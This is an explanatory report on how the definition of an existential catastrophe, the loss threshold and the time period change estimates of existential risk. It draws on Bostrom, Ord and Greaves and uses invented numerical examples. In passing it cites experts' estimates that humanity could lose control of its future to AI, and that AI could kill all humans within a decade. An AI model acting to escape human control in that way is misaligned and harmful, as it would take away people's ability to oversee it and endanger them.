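# Existential risk over a fixed period: what counts as an existential catastrophe, and how the definition changes the numbers

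## What an estimate of existential risk says

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends humanity or does comparable and lasting damage to its future. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and it now also appears in expert surveys, forecasting studies and the news. An estimate is usually one percentage for one period, such as 10% over the next eighty years.

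Two people can agree on how likely each outcome is and still give very different percentages for existential risk. Suppose both accept these invented odds for the next eighty years, and that at most one of these outcomes happens: 2% that humans die out, 3% that civilisation collapses for good while some people survive, 5% that a permanent tyranny takes over the world, and 15% that a war or pandemic kills at least a tenth of the population, after which the survivors rebuild. The first person counts only extinction and reports 2%. The second also counts permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, and reports 10%. Somebody who also counted the war or pandemic followed by recovery would report 25%. More evidence about weapons or viruses would not bring their figures together, because they disagree only about what counts as an existential catastrophe.

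### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance of that event. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats this distinction as relatively clear and finds it harder to decide which events qualify. Some writers still confuse the two terms. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, gives an example from a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in 10,000 chance of "causing an existential risk". They presumably meant that one in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, since the literal wording implies that the other 9,999 would carry no risk of extinction at all.

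Extinction means that no humans remain. It is one form of existential catastrophe, perhaps the most likely, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews only what could kill everyone, and he tells readers that he will use "existential risk" in that narrower sense. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) advise authors who mean extinction to write "extinction risk", which needs no explanation.

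A global catastrophe is very large worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible, but there is no agreed threshold for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. It was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered.

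### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom first defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) by sorting risks by scope (one person, a group, all of humankind) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover.

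*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) introduced the later wording that most people now quote. It defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The adjectives "premature" and "desirable" were new, and both affect what counts. "Premature" excludes cases where humanity dies out after achieving a reasonable share of what it could have achieved, which Bostrom calls an existential success. "Desirable" requires a value judgement, so two people with the same forecasts but different ethics may disagree about which futures to include. Bostrom accepts this and describes the concept as partly evaluative.

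He also divided existential catastrophes into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, by which he means productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum:

- human extinction before maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives and never reaches maturity;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity and can achieve only a small part of the value that was open to it;
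- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020), a book for general readers, reduced the definition to the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential" and named three kinds of outcome: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but lose civilisation everywhere and never rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A new dark age that eventually ended would not count, however terrible it was.

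Greaves regards Bostrom's later definition and Ord's as essentially equivalent. Ord can leave extinction out of the wording because it destroys potential, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase. Both definitions cover more than the word "catastrophe" suggests, and even a peaceful and fairly comfortable world could qualify. One of Bostrom's forms of stagnation is a plateau, where progress stops for good at a level perhaps somewhat above today's. Ord, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, likewise says that locking in the present state of civilisation would count if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it. Neither person in the invented example allowed for such an outcome, and a strict follower of Bostrom would have to add its probability to the 10%.

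### Why estimates cover a period, and why eighty years

Without a fixed period, the chance of extinction is 100%, because humanity will die out eventually, if only from the heat death of the universe, as Greaves observes. One could instead estimate the chance of a premature end over all time, but that depends on dangers thousands or millions of years away that nobody can assess now. A finite period limits the estimate to hazards that people can study and perhaps do something about.

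Using a fixed period also makes it possible to compare different hazards. Astronomers estimate that in an average century the Earth has roughly a one in 1.5 million chance of being hit by an asteroid ten kilometres across. That figure can be compared with a guess about engineered pandemics only if the guess also covers a century.

Researchers have never settled on one period for estimates of existential risk. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk "in this century" were fairly typical. He cited an informal 2008 poll, mainly of academic experts, whose median answer was a 19% chance of human extinction before the century's end. He also cited the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, whose assumed extinction rate works out to 9.5% over a hundred years. Both figures cover only extinction, although he cited them in support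 of estimates of total existential risk, and their periods end in different years.

The eighty-year period has no theoretical basis. It was roughly the time left until 2100 when Ord's book appeared and much of this literature was written. In February 2021, a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, discussing forecasts to the end of the century, imagined a forecaster in 2100 boasting of a prediction made "80 years ago". "By 2100" and "over the next eighty years" then meant nearly the same thing. In December 2026, 2100 is about 74 years away, and eighty years runs to 2106. Someone who said 10% by 2100 in 2020 and says 10% over the next eighty years today has therefore changed the period, leaving out six years that humanity has already survived and adding the six years after 2100.

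An estimate of existential risk needs both the date it was made and the date the period it covers ends. The first date matters partly because probability, in Bostrom's sense, is the confidence a reasonable observer should have on current evidence, which can change from year to year even if the underlying danger stays the same.

### What "10% over the next eighty years" leaves open

The sentence "the existential risk over the next eighty years is 10%" gives a number and a length of time, but a reader has to guess at least seven other things.

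Estimates of existential risk differ most obviously in the kind of loss they cover. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some of the claims concern human extinction, others concern the collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe, and some have no stated severity. Even people who know the subject well switch between outcomes. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Wiblin introduced the table of estimates in Ord's book as chances of human extinction within a hundred years. Ord described the total as the chance that humanity fails to get through the century "with our potential intact", which also includes irrevocable collapse.

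A definition also needs a threshold for how much of the future an event must destroy. Ord deliberately leaves this vague, requiring that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone and that very little remain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to define the catastrophe by lost expected value, and require the loss of "a large fraction" of it. Greaves says of a similar definition that the fraction could be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. An event that removed 60% of the future's value would count under a 50% threshold but not under a 90% one.

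Permanence raises a different problem, since the estimate covers only eighty years and a permanent catastrophe lasts for ever. If a world dictatorship took power in 2090 and looked unshakeable when the period ended in 2106, a forecaster might count it at once, or count it only if it never fell. In the second case, nobody alive in 2106 could say whether the forecast had come true.

An estimate also needs a rule for dating the catastrophe. If warming passed a point of no return in 2095 and destroyed civilisation two centuries later, Ord would place the existential catastrophe in 2095, because he dates it by the loss of potential and by the last time people could have acted. A forecaster who dates it by the collapse itself would put it far outside the period.

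It isn't obvious who counts as humanity. Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers whatever people might evolve into or turn themselves into, and he sees no reason to think that the boundary of the species *Homo sapiens* coincides with what matters. An explanatory page from his former institute, quoted on the Alignment Forum, goes further, stating that it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if people merged with intelligent machines or replaced themselves with them, though it might be if the new beings had far worse lives. The disappearance of every human might therefore not count, which would surprise most readers of a headline about human extinction.

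People often repeat a risk estimate without saying which causes it covers. A 10% risk from all causes together is a much milder claim about artificial intelligence than a 10% risk from artificial intelligence alone. Ord puts the risk from AI alone at 10% over the century. He combined an even chance that somebody builds something more intelligent than humanity with a one in five chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future through the transition. The estimate covers any such loss of control, even if not everyone dies.

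Finally, a forecaster has to assume something about how much people will do to prevent a catastrophe. Ord's best guess for the century, one in six, allows for the precautions he expects people to take, and he would put it at about one in three if they carried on mostly ignoring the risks. Beard and colleagues generally read estimates as forecasts for a world that keeps reducing risk about as much as it did when the estimate was made. Ord admits that "business as usual" is hard to define, but a forecast that allows for people's reactions also has to allow for their reactions to the forecast itself, since an alarming estimate may prompt efforts that bring the risk below it.

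### A figure with one outcome and one period

A recent estimate about AI shows how much a few extra words can clarify. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about rapid advances and self-improvement.

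Hubinger named one outcome, one cause and a period that ends around September 2036. The outcome, the death of all humans, is permanent and can be identified without a threshold of lost value. His figure of "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, so 11% and 60% would both satisfy it. He did not say whether the deaths must occur within the decade or only the point after which nobody could prevent them. He also did not state what he assumed about prevention, although he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

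Other statements that circulated the same week sound similar but concern different events. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's number alongside computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction from AI and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The article gives no period for Hinton's or Amodei's estimate. These figures are not enough to rank Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei by pessimism, since Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction.

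If Hubinger's figure is right, the chance of human extinction from any cause over the next eighty years is also above 10%, because adding causes or lengthening the period cannot lower a probability. Concluding that existential risk is above 10% requires the further assumption that no successors worth counting as humanity survive. The reverse does not follow, because someone could put existential risk over eighty years at 10%, attribute all of it to a permanent dictatorship late in the century, and think Hubinger is almost certainly wrong.

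## Definitions by extinction, by lost value and by lost potential

Hubinger's estimate concerned the death of all humans, which is about the easiest outcome to describe and check. Most philosophers who write about existential risk want a broader concept, because some futures in which people survive could be nearly as bad. Greaves sorts the possible definitions by whether they measure extinction, the loss of actual value, the loss of expected value, or the loss of potential. She favours one of them but describes most of her arguments as far from conclusive.

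### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with a similar definition, the end of our descendants' existence, and like it because it draws a natural line that is easy to understand. It also needs no theory of value, so forecasters with opposed ethical views can still agree on whether anybody is alive in 2106.

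*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent loss of human influence. People live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt. It isn't enough to show that a technology could cause a regional war, a financial collapse or even an unprecedented global disaster. Even universal infertility would not be extinction while people remained alive. If it began in 2050, the youngest people would be 56 at the end of the eighty-year period, so under a strict definition extinction would not yet have occurred.

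Greaves repairs the simple definition in much the same way as Bostrom, but adds the word "sentient", to get the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This definition depends on where the life originated, not on where it now lives. If people had moved to other planets before the Earth became uninhabitable, nothing terrible need have happened. If everyone died while an unrelated alien civilisation survived elsewhere, the loss would be just as great as if there were no aliens.

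"Premature" is hard to define. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari takes up a doubt from the philosopher James Lenman. A person's early death is tragic partly because we know roughly how a human life goes, but a species has no normal lifespan to cut short. Whether humanity is young or old today depends on how much longer it lasts. Maheshwari imagines Ord replying that humanity has a goal, to fulfil its potential, and that it is still very young on a geological timescale. She then wonders how anyone would establish whether humanity had already reached that goal. This difficulty matters little over eighty years, because nearly everyone who thinks the long future could be valuable would call extinction by 2106 premature. It would matter far more in an estimate covering a million years.

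The more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, as well as a case Greaves describes in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although the regime had done most of the damage thousands of years earlier. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes human extinction as "neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe", and includes futures in which evolution gradually eliminates everything of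 value while life continues.

Some writers still prefer the narrow meaning. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both sides of the debate about AI use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether the terms differ in meaning. Since most of that debate is about extinction, they propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction. This would suit many discussions of AI, but "extinction risk" already has that meaning, and the broader concept would lose its name. Greaves has some sympathy with people who find "existential" an odd word for outcomes in which humanity continues to exist. She takes this as a reason to rename the broader concept, which would still need a definition.

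### Value lost in fact

Greaves includes the other outcomes by using extinction as a benchmark. An existential catastrophe is then any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. One can judge how bad an event is ex post, by what actually follows from it, or ex ante, by what it was reasonable to expect when it happened.

Ex ante and ex post judgments can differ even for an event in the distant past. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their report online, a reader asked whether there had ever been an existential catastrophe. One commenter suggested the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, and said it had left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans. Another doubted that humanity had lost most of its expected value, given how things turned out, but conceded that it would have looked different beforehand. If the first commenter's account is right, an observer at the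 time should have thought extinction quite likely, so humanity's prospects had collapsed ex ante. They had not collapsed ex post, because the survivors' descendants went on to spread across the world.

On the ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the future of humanity to lose a large fraction of its value. Greaves measures that value as the amount that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This value therefore includes the effects people have on other animals, but not the pleasures of aliens whom humanity never affects.

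This definition is somewhat intuitive. If a world dictatorship falls after ten years and humanity recovers fully, it is natural to say that no existential catastrophe occurred, however hopeless things seemed. But nobody living under the dictatorship could be sure whether one had occurred. Forecasters can still estimate the risk because they need only the chance that such an event happens and the chance that it then proves as damaging as feared.

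Greaves's main worry about the definition is a case in which a trivial act has terrible effects. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The small delay changes whom that person meets and when, which affects which children are born, and within a few generations different people are alive than would otherwise have been. A century later, one of them founds a permanent totalitarian state. Your help led to the loss of most of the future's value, so by this definition it seems to be an existential catastrophe.

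One response she considers is to accept the verdict, strange as it is. Nothing harmful follows from it, because nobody could have foreseen the effect and refusing to help was equally likely to lead to disaster. Nobody would have a reason to spend money on stopping people from crossing roads.

Another response is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was a catastrophe partly because "the tsunami" includes the deaths, whereas a walk across the road includes no such harm. Greaves rejects this rule because it would also exclude the central cases of existential catastrophe. Most of what humanity would lose through extinction or a permanent tyranny would be lost over the following centuries and millennia, outside any natural boundary of the event.

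One could also require the causal chain to be reasonably predictable, or to be robust, so that small changes in circumstances would not have broken it. That would exclude the road-crossing. But a definition that counts only predictable losses is close to an ex ante definition, and Greaves thinks it may be more natural to adopt one openly.

The oddity would change an estimate for a fixed period. If a tyranny in 2130 has trivial causes in the 2030s, and each of those causes counts as an existential catastrophe, then an estimate for the years to 2106 has to include the tyranny. The figure for eighty years would rise towards the figure for all time, because almost any later disaster will have some small and unforeseeable cause within the period.

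### Expected value lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe ex ante, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted a definition that could handle partial losses. Bostrom's definition requires the permanent destruction of potential, which makes it unclear whether to count an event that destroys most of humanity's prospects but leaves some hope, such as the rise of a dictatorship that humanity has a slight chance of escaping.

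An invented example shows how changing from an ex post to an ex ante definition affects an estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that civilisation collapses worldwide by 2106, and that survivors would have a one in five chance of rebuilding fully. If they never rebuild, nearly all the value of the future is lost. An ex post definition counts only the collapses that prove permanent, which add four percentage points to existential risk. An ex ante definition counts any collapse that removes enough expected value when it happens. Each collapse here removes roughly 80%, so the risk of collapse adds the full five points if the threshold is a 50% loss, and nothing if the threshold is 90%.

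"Value" in this definition means whatever we care about, so it plays the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's. One reader of the announcement complained that the definition depends entirely on that word, and suggested that for Christians, irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. One author confirmed that "value" was deliberately subjective and thought it appropriate that what counts as an existential catastrophe should depend on a moral framework. The definition does not require utilitarianism or any other moral theory.

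Cotton-Barratt and Ord specified objective probabilities so that news of a threat would not count as the catastrophe. If astronomers discovered a comet on course to destroy the Earth, everyone's expectations for the future would plunge on the day of the announcement. With subjective probabilities, the announcement itself would seem to be the catastrophe, even though the comet was already on its way. When asked where objective probabilities come from, one of the two suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

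Greaves agrees that the definition can't rest on mere opinion. A bad day might make someone despair of humanity, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. She prefers evidential probabilities, which, like Bostrom's, depend on how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, not on what anyone believes. They can differ between people as well as over time.

This choice leads to a puzzle about the past. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so adding it again makes no difference to expected value, and the takeover appears not to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened. She compares the puzzle with a problem in the philosophy of science, where a theory seems to gain no support from facts scientists already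 knew, and expects a solution to one to solve the other.

The alternative Greaves takes most seriously is to use objective chances of the kind used in ordinary descriptions of large-scale events. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". That may have been a fact about the political situation, even if the movement of every particle was fixed in advance. A catastrophe would then be a large fall in expected value between two dates, as measured by those chances. However, it is unclear which level of description should set them, since the chances might differ between psychology, biology and political science. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but she thinks a reasonable person could choose either.

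### The formula

Greaves turns the proposal into an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the value of each possible way the world could go.
- p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports at the time of the assessment.
- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future, calculated with those probabilities.
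- C is the event in question, such as a war or a takeover.
- p_C is the same set of probabilities, revised on the assumption that C happens. There is more than one way to revise them, and the choice matters when C is only evidence of a disaster.
- X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is the set of probabilities revised on the assumption that X happens.
- α (alpha) is the loss threshold, a large fraction below 1.

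The left side is the expected value that C removes. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would remove, which is what Greaves means by the expected value of humanity's future. C is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of that amount.

Both sides of the formula are differences in value, so adding the same amount to the value of every possible future would change neither side, and nobody has to decide which future has a value of zero. The formula assumes that extinction is painless so that the suffering involved in dying does not affect the size of the loss used for comparison. An event can remove more than 100% of the future's expected value. A slow extinction by famine would do so, because it adds misery to the loss of the future, and so would a permanent world of torture.

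Greaves accepts either 50% or 90% for α because she thinks it should be as vague as the concept of an existential catastrophe. Other authors lean towards a stricter threshold. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* would reword Ord's definition to require the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. It would class smaller permanent losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", and it notes that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value.

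The choice of α can double an estimate. In the invented odds at the start of this report, extinction had a 2% chance, permanent collapse 3% and permanent tyranny 5%. If collapse would remove 95% of the future's expected value and tyranny 70%, existential risk is 10% with α at 50%. Raising α to 90% excludes tyranny and lowers the risk to 5%.

As it stands, the formula does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which a sadist creates more people in the twenty-first century than the total number expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal. If the number of victims is large enough, this reduces expected value as much as extinction would, although humanity's later prospects are unchanged. Greaves accepts that one might want to exclude such a case to focus on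 the losses that people actually worry about, which lower the value of the whole future. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with the fraction measured against immediate painless extinction.

Another objection, which permanence does not remove, is that expected value can depend heavily on unlikely futures. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the future is worth 100 and a 1% chance that humanity settles the galaxy and the future is worth a million. The expected value is 10,099, and 99% of it comes from the unlikely future. An event that made settling the galaxy impossible would count as an existential catastrophe under any plausible threshold, even though the future would almost certainly have been the same without it. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement raised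 this problem and hesitated to call such a loss a catastrophe. Somebody replied that Bostrom had this kind of loss in mind, since a small chance of spreading through the galaxy may carry much of the value at stake. If the reply is right, an estimate of existential risk can depend on how good the very best futures would be, which is much harder to study than pandemics or wars.

### Missing a good outcome

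The same feature makes it hard to separate losing something valuable from failing to gain it. Greaves explores this with a simple model in which S is a claim about the future, such as that humanity one day settles other planets. The future is far better if S is true than if it is false, but even if S is false, the future is far better than extinction.

In an example with invented numbers, the future is worth 100 with S, 5 without S, and 0 if humanity goes extinct at once. If S has a 50% chance, the expected value is 52.5. An event that rules out S reduces it to 5, a loss of slightly more than 90%. That event is an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%, although nobody has died and the world may look the same as it did the day before. If S has only a 10% chance, the expected value is 14.5, and ruling out S removes 9.5, or about 66%. That is an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but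 not with α at 90%.

| Chance of S beforehand | Expected value | Share of expected value lost without S | Gain with S certain, as a multiple of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95 | 16% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 66% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 95% | 95.25 | 95% | 0.05 |

With these values, ruling out S counts under the 50% threshold whenever its chance was above about 5%, and under the 90% threshold only when its chance was above about 47%. This makes estimates awkward to compare. Suppose two forecasters both see a 10% chance that something rules out S in the next eighty years, and both use the 90% threshold. The optimist, who gave S an even chance, adds ten percentage points to their estimate of existential risk, while the pessimist, who gave it one chance in ten, adds none. The pessimist reports the lower risk despite thinking less of humanity's prospects, because they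 expected less value from S in the first place.

The last column of the table shows the opposite kind of event, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an *existential eucatastrophe*. Such an event leaves much more expected value than there was before, and they call the chance of one *existential hope*. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. Greaves requires the gain to be at least comparable to the entire existing expected value of humanity's future. The origin of life probably qualifies, and perhaps the emergence of multicellular life and of intelligence, if they were unlikely beforehand. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past case and space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

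When S has a 50% chance, making it certain is a eucatastrophe and ruling it out is a catastrophe, so anyone who makes S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The sizes of these two effects differ when S is already very likely or very unlikely. At 95%, S is already largely expected, so making it certain adds little, while ruling it out would be a disaster. At 1%, ruling S out removes only 16% of expected value, but making it certain would multiply expected value by almost seventeen.

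They can also differ because of what we count as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event with a date, but never founding one is the absence of an event, so it has no date to place inside or outside an eighty-year period. Greaves thinks one could reasonably call the settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. A war that destroyed the means of leaving the Earth could still qualify as a catastrophe, because it would make settlement much less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar point about a planet on which life might have arisen but never did. They find it clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

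Even with a precise definition, an estimate of existential risk leaves out the chance of a eucatastrophe. A world with a 10% existential risk and a good chance of a eucatastrophe could have much better prospects than one with a 5% risk and no such chance.

### If extinction would not be so bad

Every definition that judges other outcomes by comparing them with extinction assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves gives the usual argument for this. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and they alone have developed technology that greatly raises living standards and could take life beyond the Earth. Under totalism, the view that the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, extinction could therefore prevent a vast amount of good. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without adding up welfare.

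Several other views make the assumption doubtful. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Never coming into existence is not worse for anybody, so it is less clear how bad the absence of future people is. The end of humanity would also prevent a great deal of suffering as well as happiness, and on a view that gives strong priority to reducing suffering, preventing the suffering might matter more than losing the happiness. Others argue that humans harm other animals so badly that our early extinction would be good overall, even if one simply adds up welfare across all species.

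On such views the formula can give absurd results. Suppose somebody thinks the expected value of the future is 10 points below that of immediate painless extinction. The bracket on the right side is then −10, and with α at 50% the threshold is −5. An event that changes nothing removes 0 points of expected value, which is greater than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Immediate extinction raises expected value by 10 points, which is a loss of −10, so it does not count. If the future is only slightly better than extinction, the results are less absurd, but quite small losses still count.

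Greaves acknowledges that her definition picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. She answers that people who reject this assumption would need a different benchmark, but would probably still want a concept of existential catastrophe, because most of them would agree that a permanent totalitarian takeover is a disaster on that scale. The right benchmark depends on why they think extinction is not so bad. If the reason is the harm people do to animals, they could measure the loss by the intrinsic value of human lives alone. She doesn't work out a suffering-focused benchmark.

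The choice of benchmark can change which outcomes count toward the total. Someone who thinks that extinction and collapse would prevent more suffering than happiness, and that permanent tyranny would be full of misery, might include only the tyranny in the opening example and report an existential risk of 5%.

### Lost potential

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are by far the most widely used, and both refer to humanity's potential, but neither author says exactly what potential is. Ord, in a note that Convergence Analysis quotes, calls it "a deliberate choice" not to define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Maheshwari points out that if potential is simply the range of futures open to humanity, it includes genocides and endless wars, and it would be odd to lament extinction for ruling those out. She suggests counting only the good futures, or saying that extinction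 is bad because it prevents one particular kind of future, in which humanity fulfils its positive potential. Either suggestion settles which futures matter, but not how likely a future has to be to count.

Greaves examines three possible meanings of "potential": the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, and the expected value of the future assuming humanity follows the best available course of action.

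Equating potential with the best possible future fits everyday use, in which a child's potential is what the child could achieve, however unlikely. But taken literally, this kind of potential hardly ever falls, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place. Counting only realistic possibilities would exclude such cases, but it would also bring probabilities back into the definition. A more practical problem is that an event can make the best future very unlikely without ruling it out. In the example above, suppose that a war cuts the chance of S from 50% to 1%. The best possible future is still worth 100, so potential in this sense has not changed, but expected value has fallen from 52.5 to 5.95, a loss of almost 89%.

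Assuming that humanity will act as well as it can causes a different problem. Many of the outcomes that worry people are bad because humanity would not act well. If a sensible worldwide policy would make S almost certain, but a new regime has no intention of adopting it, S becomes very unlikely. The policy is still available, so on this reading humanity has lost none of its potential. Greaves rejects the reading because it leaves out cases like permanent dictatorship, which the concept is meant to include.

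The remaining option is to read "potential" as expected value. Greaves concludes that a definition by lost potential is then perfectly acceptable, and equivalent to the definition she already has. She finds it less confusing to drop the word "potential" from the official definition.

Readers who take "potential" in its everyday sense may still classify the same event differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares humanity's situation with the most optimistic future it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. If S has a 10% chance and an event rules it out, the value of the best possible future falls from 100 to 5, a loss of 95%, while expected value falls by about 66%. With the threshold at a 90% loss, the event is an existential catastrophe for someone who measures the best possible future but not for someone who measures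 expected value.

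## Whether the death or permanent loss of most people counts

"The loss of most of humanity" could mean that most people alive die, after which the population recovers, or that the population stays far smaller permanently. Either can happen without the other. A plague might kill nearly everybody but leave survivors whose descendants restore the population within centuries. A ruined climate might keep the population low permanently without a wave of deaths, if people had fewer children. Losing most of humanity's potential is a third kind of loss, which could happen under a permanent tyranny even if all 8 billion people survived. Anyone who includes "the loss of most of humanity" in an estimate of existential risk has to specify which of these losses they mean.

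### Parfit's comparison

Most discussions start from a thought experiment in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the reverse.

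A count of deaths supports the majority view. With 8 billion people alive, the war that kills 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only another 80 million. Parfit looked instead at how much of human history each war would prevent. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If people don't destroy themselves, history so far may be a tiny fraction of all civilised history, and the war that kills everyone would prevent the rest.

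Parfit thought that people with very different values could accept this. Classical utilitarians would point to the enormous amount of happiness that extinction would prevent. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world community. They could agree because the highest achievements in these areas would probably come in future centuries.

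The argument holds only if the surviving 1% carry civilisation on, which Parfit took for granted. *High risk, low reward*, a more recent paper that retells the example, adds that recovery would take centuries. If the survivors never rebuilt, the war that killed 99% would also destroy most of what Parfit hoped for, and the difference in how bad the two wars are would be much smaller.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess that most people see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99% of people than between that catastrophe and extinction. They used a catastrophe that kills 80% instead, and asked the question only of participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Of these, 23% in a British sample and 19% in an American one thought, as Parfit did, that the step to extinction was the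 greater difference. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when participants read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, and to 77% and 67% when they read that this future would be better than today in every way.

In another version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. This doubled the British share to 47%, but the American share rose only to 29%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to neglect the long-term consequences. If a public survey about existential catastrophe doesn't mention recovery, the answers may therefore reflect opinions about mass death.

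### The thresholds in use

Nobody can score a forecast about "most of humanity" unless "most" is given a number. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 forecasters about two outcomes, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the organisers. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which would now be over 800 million people. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so forecasters did not have to predict the fate of every isolated group.

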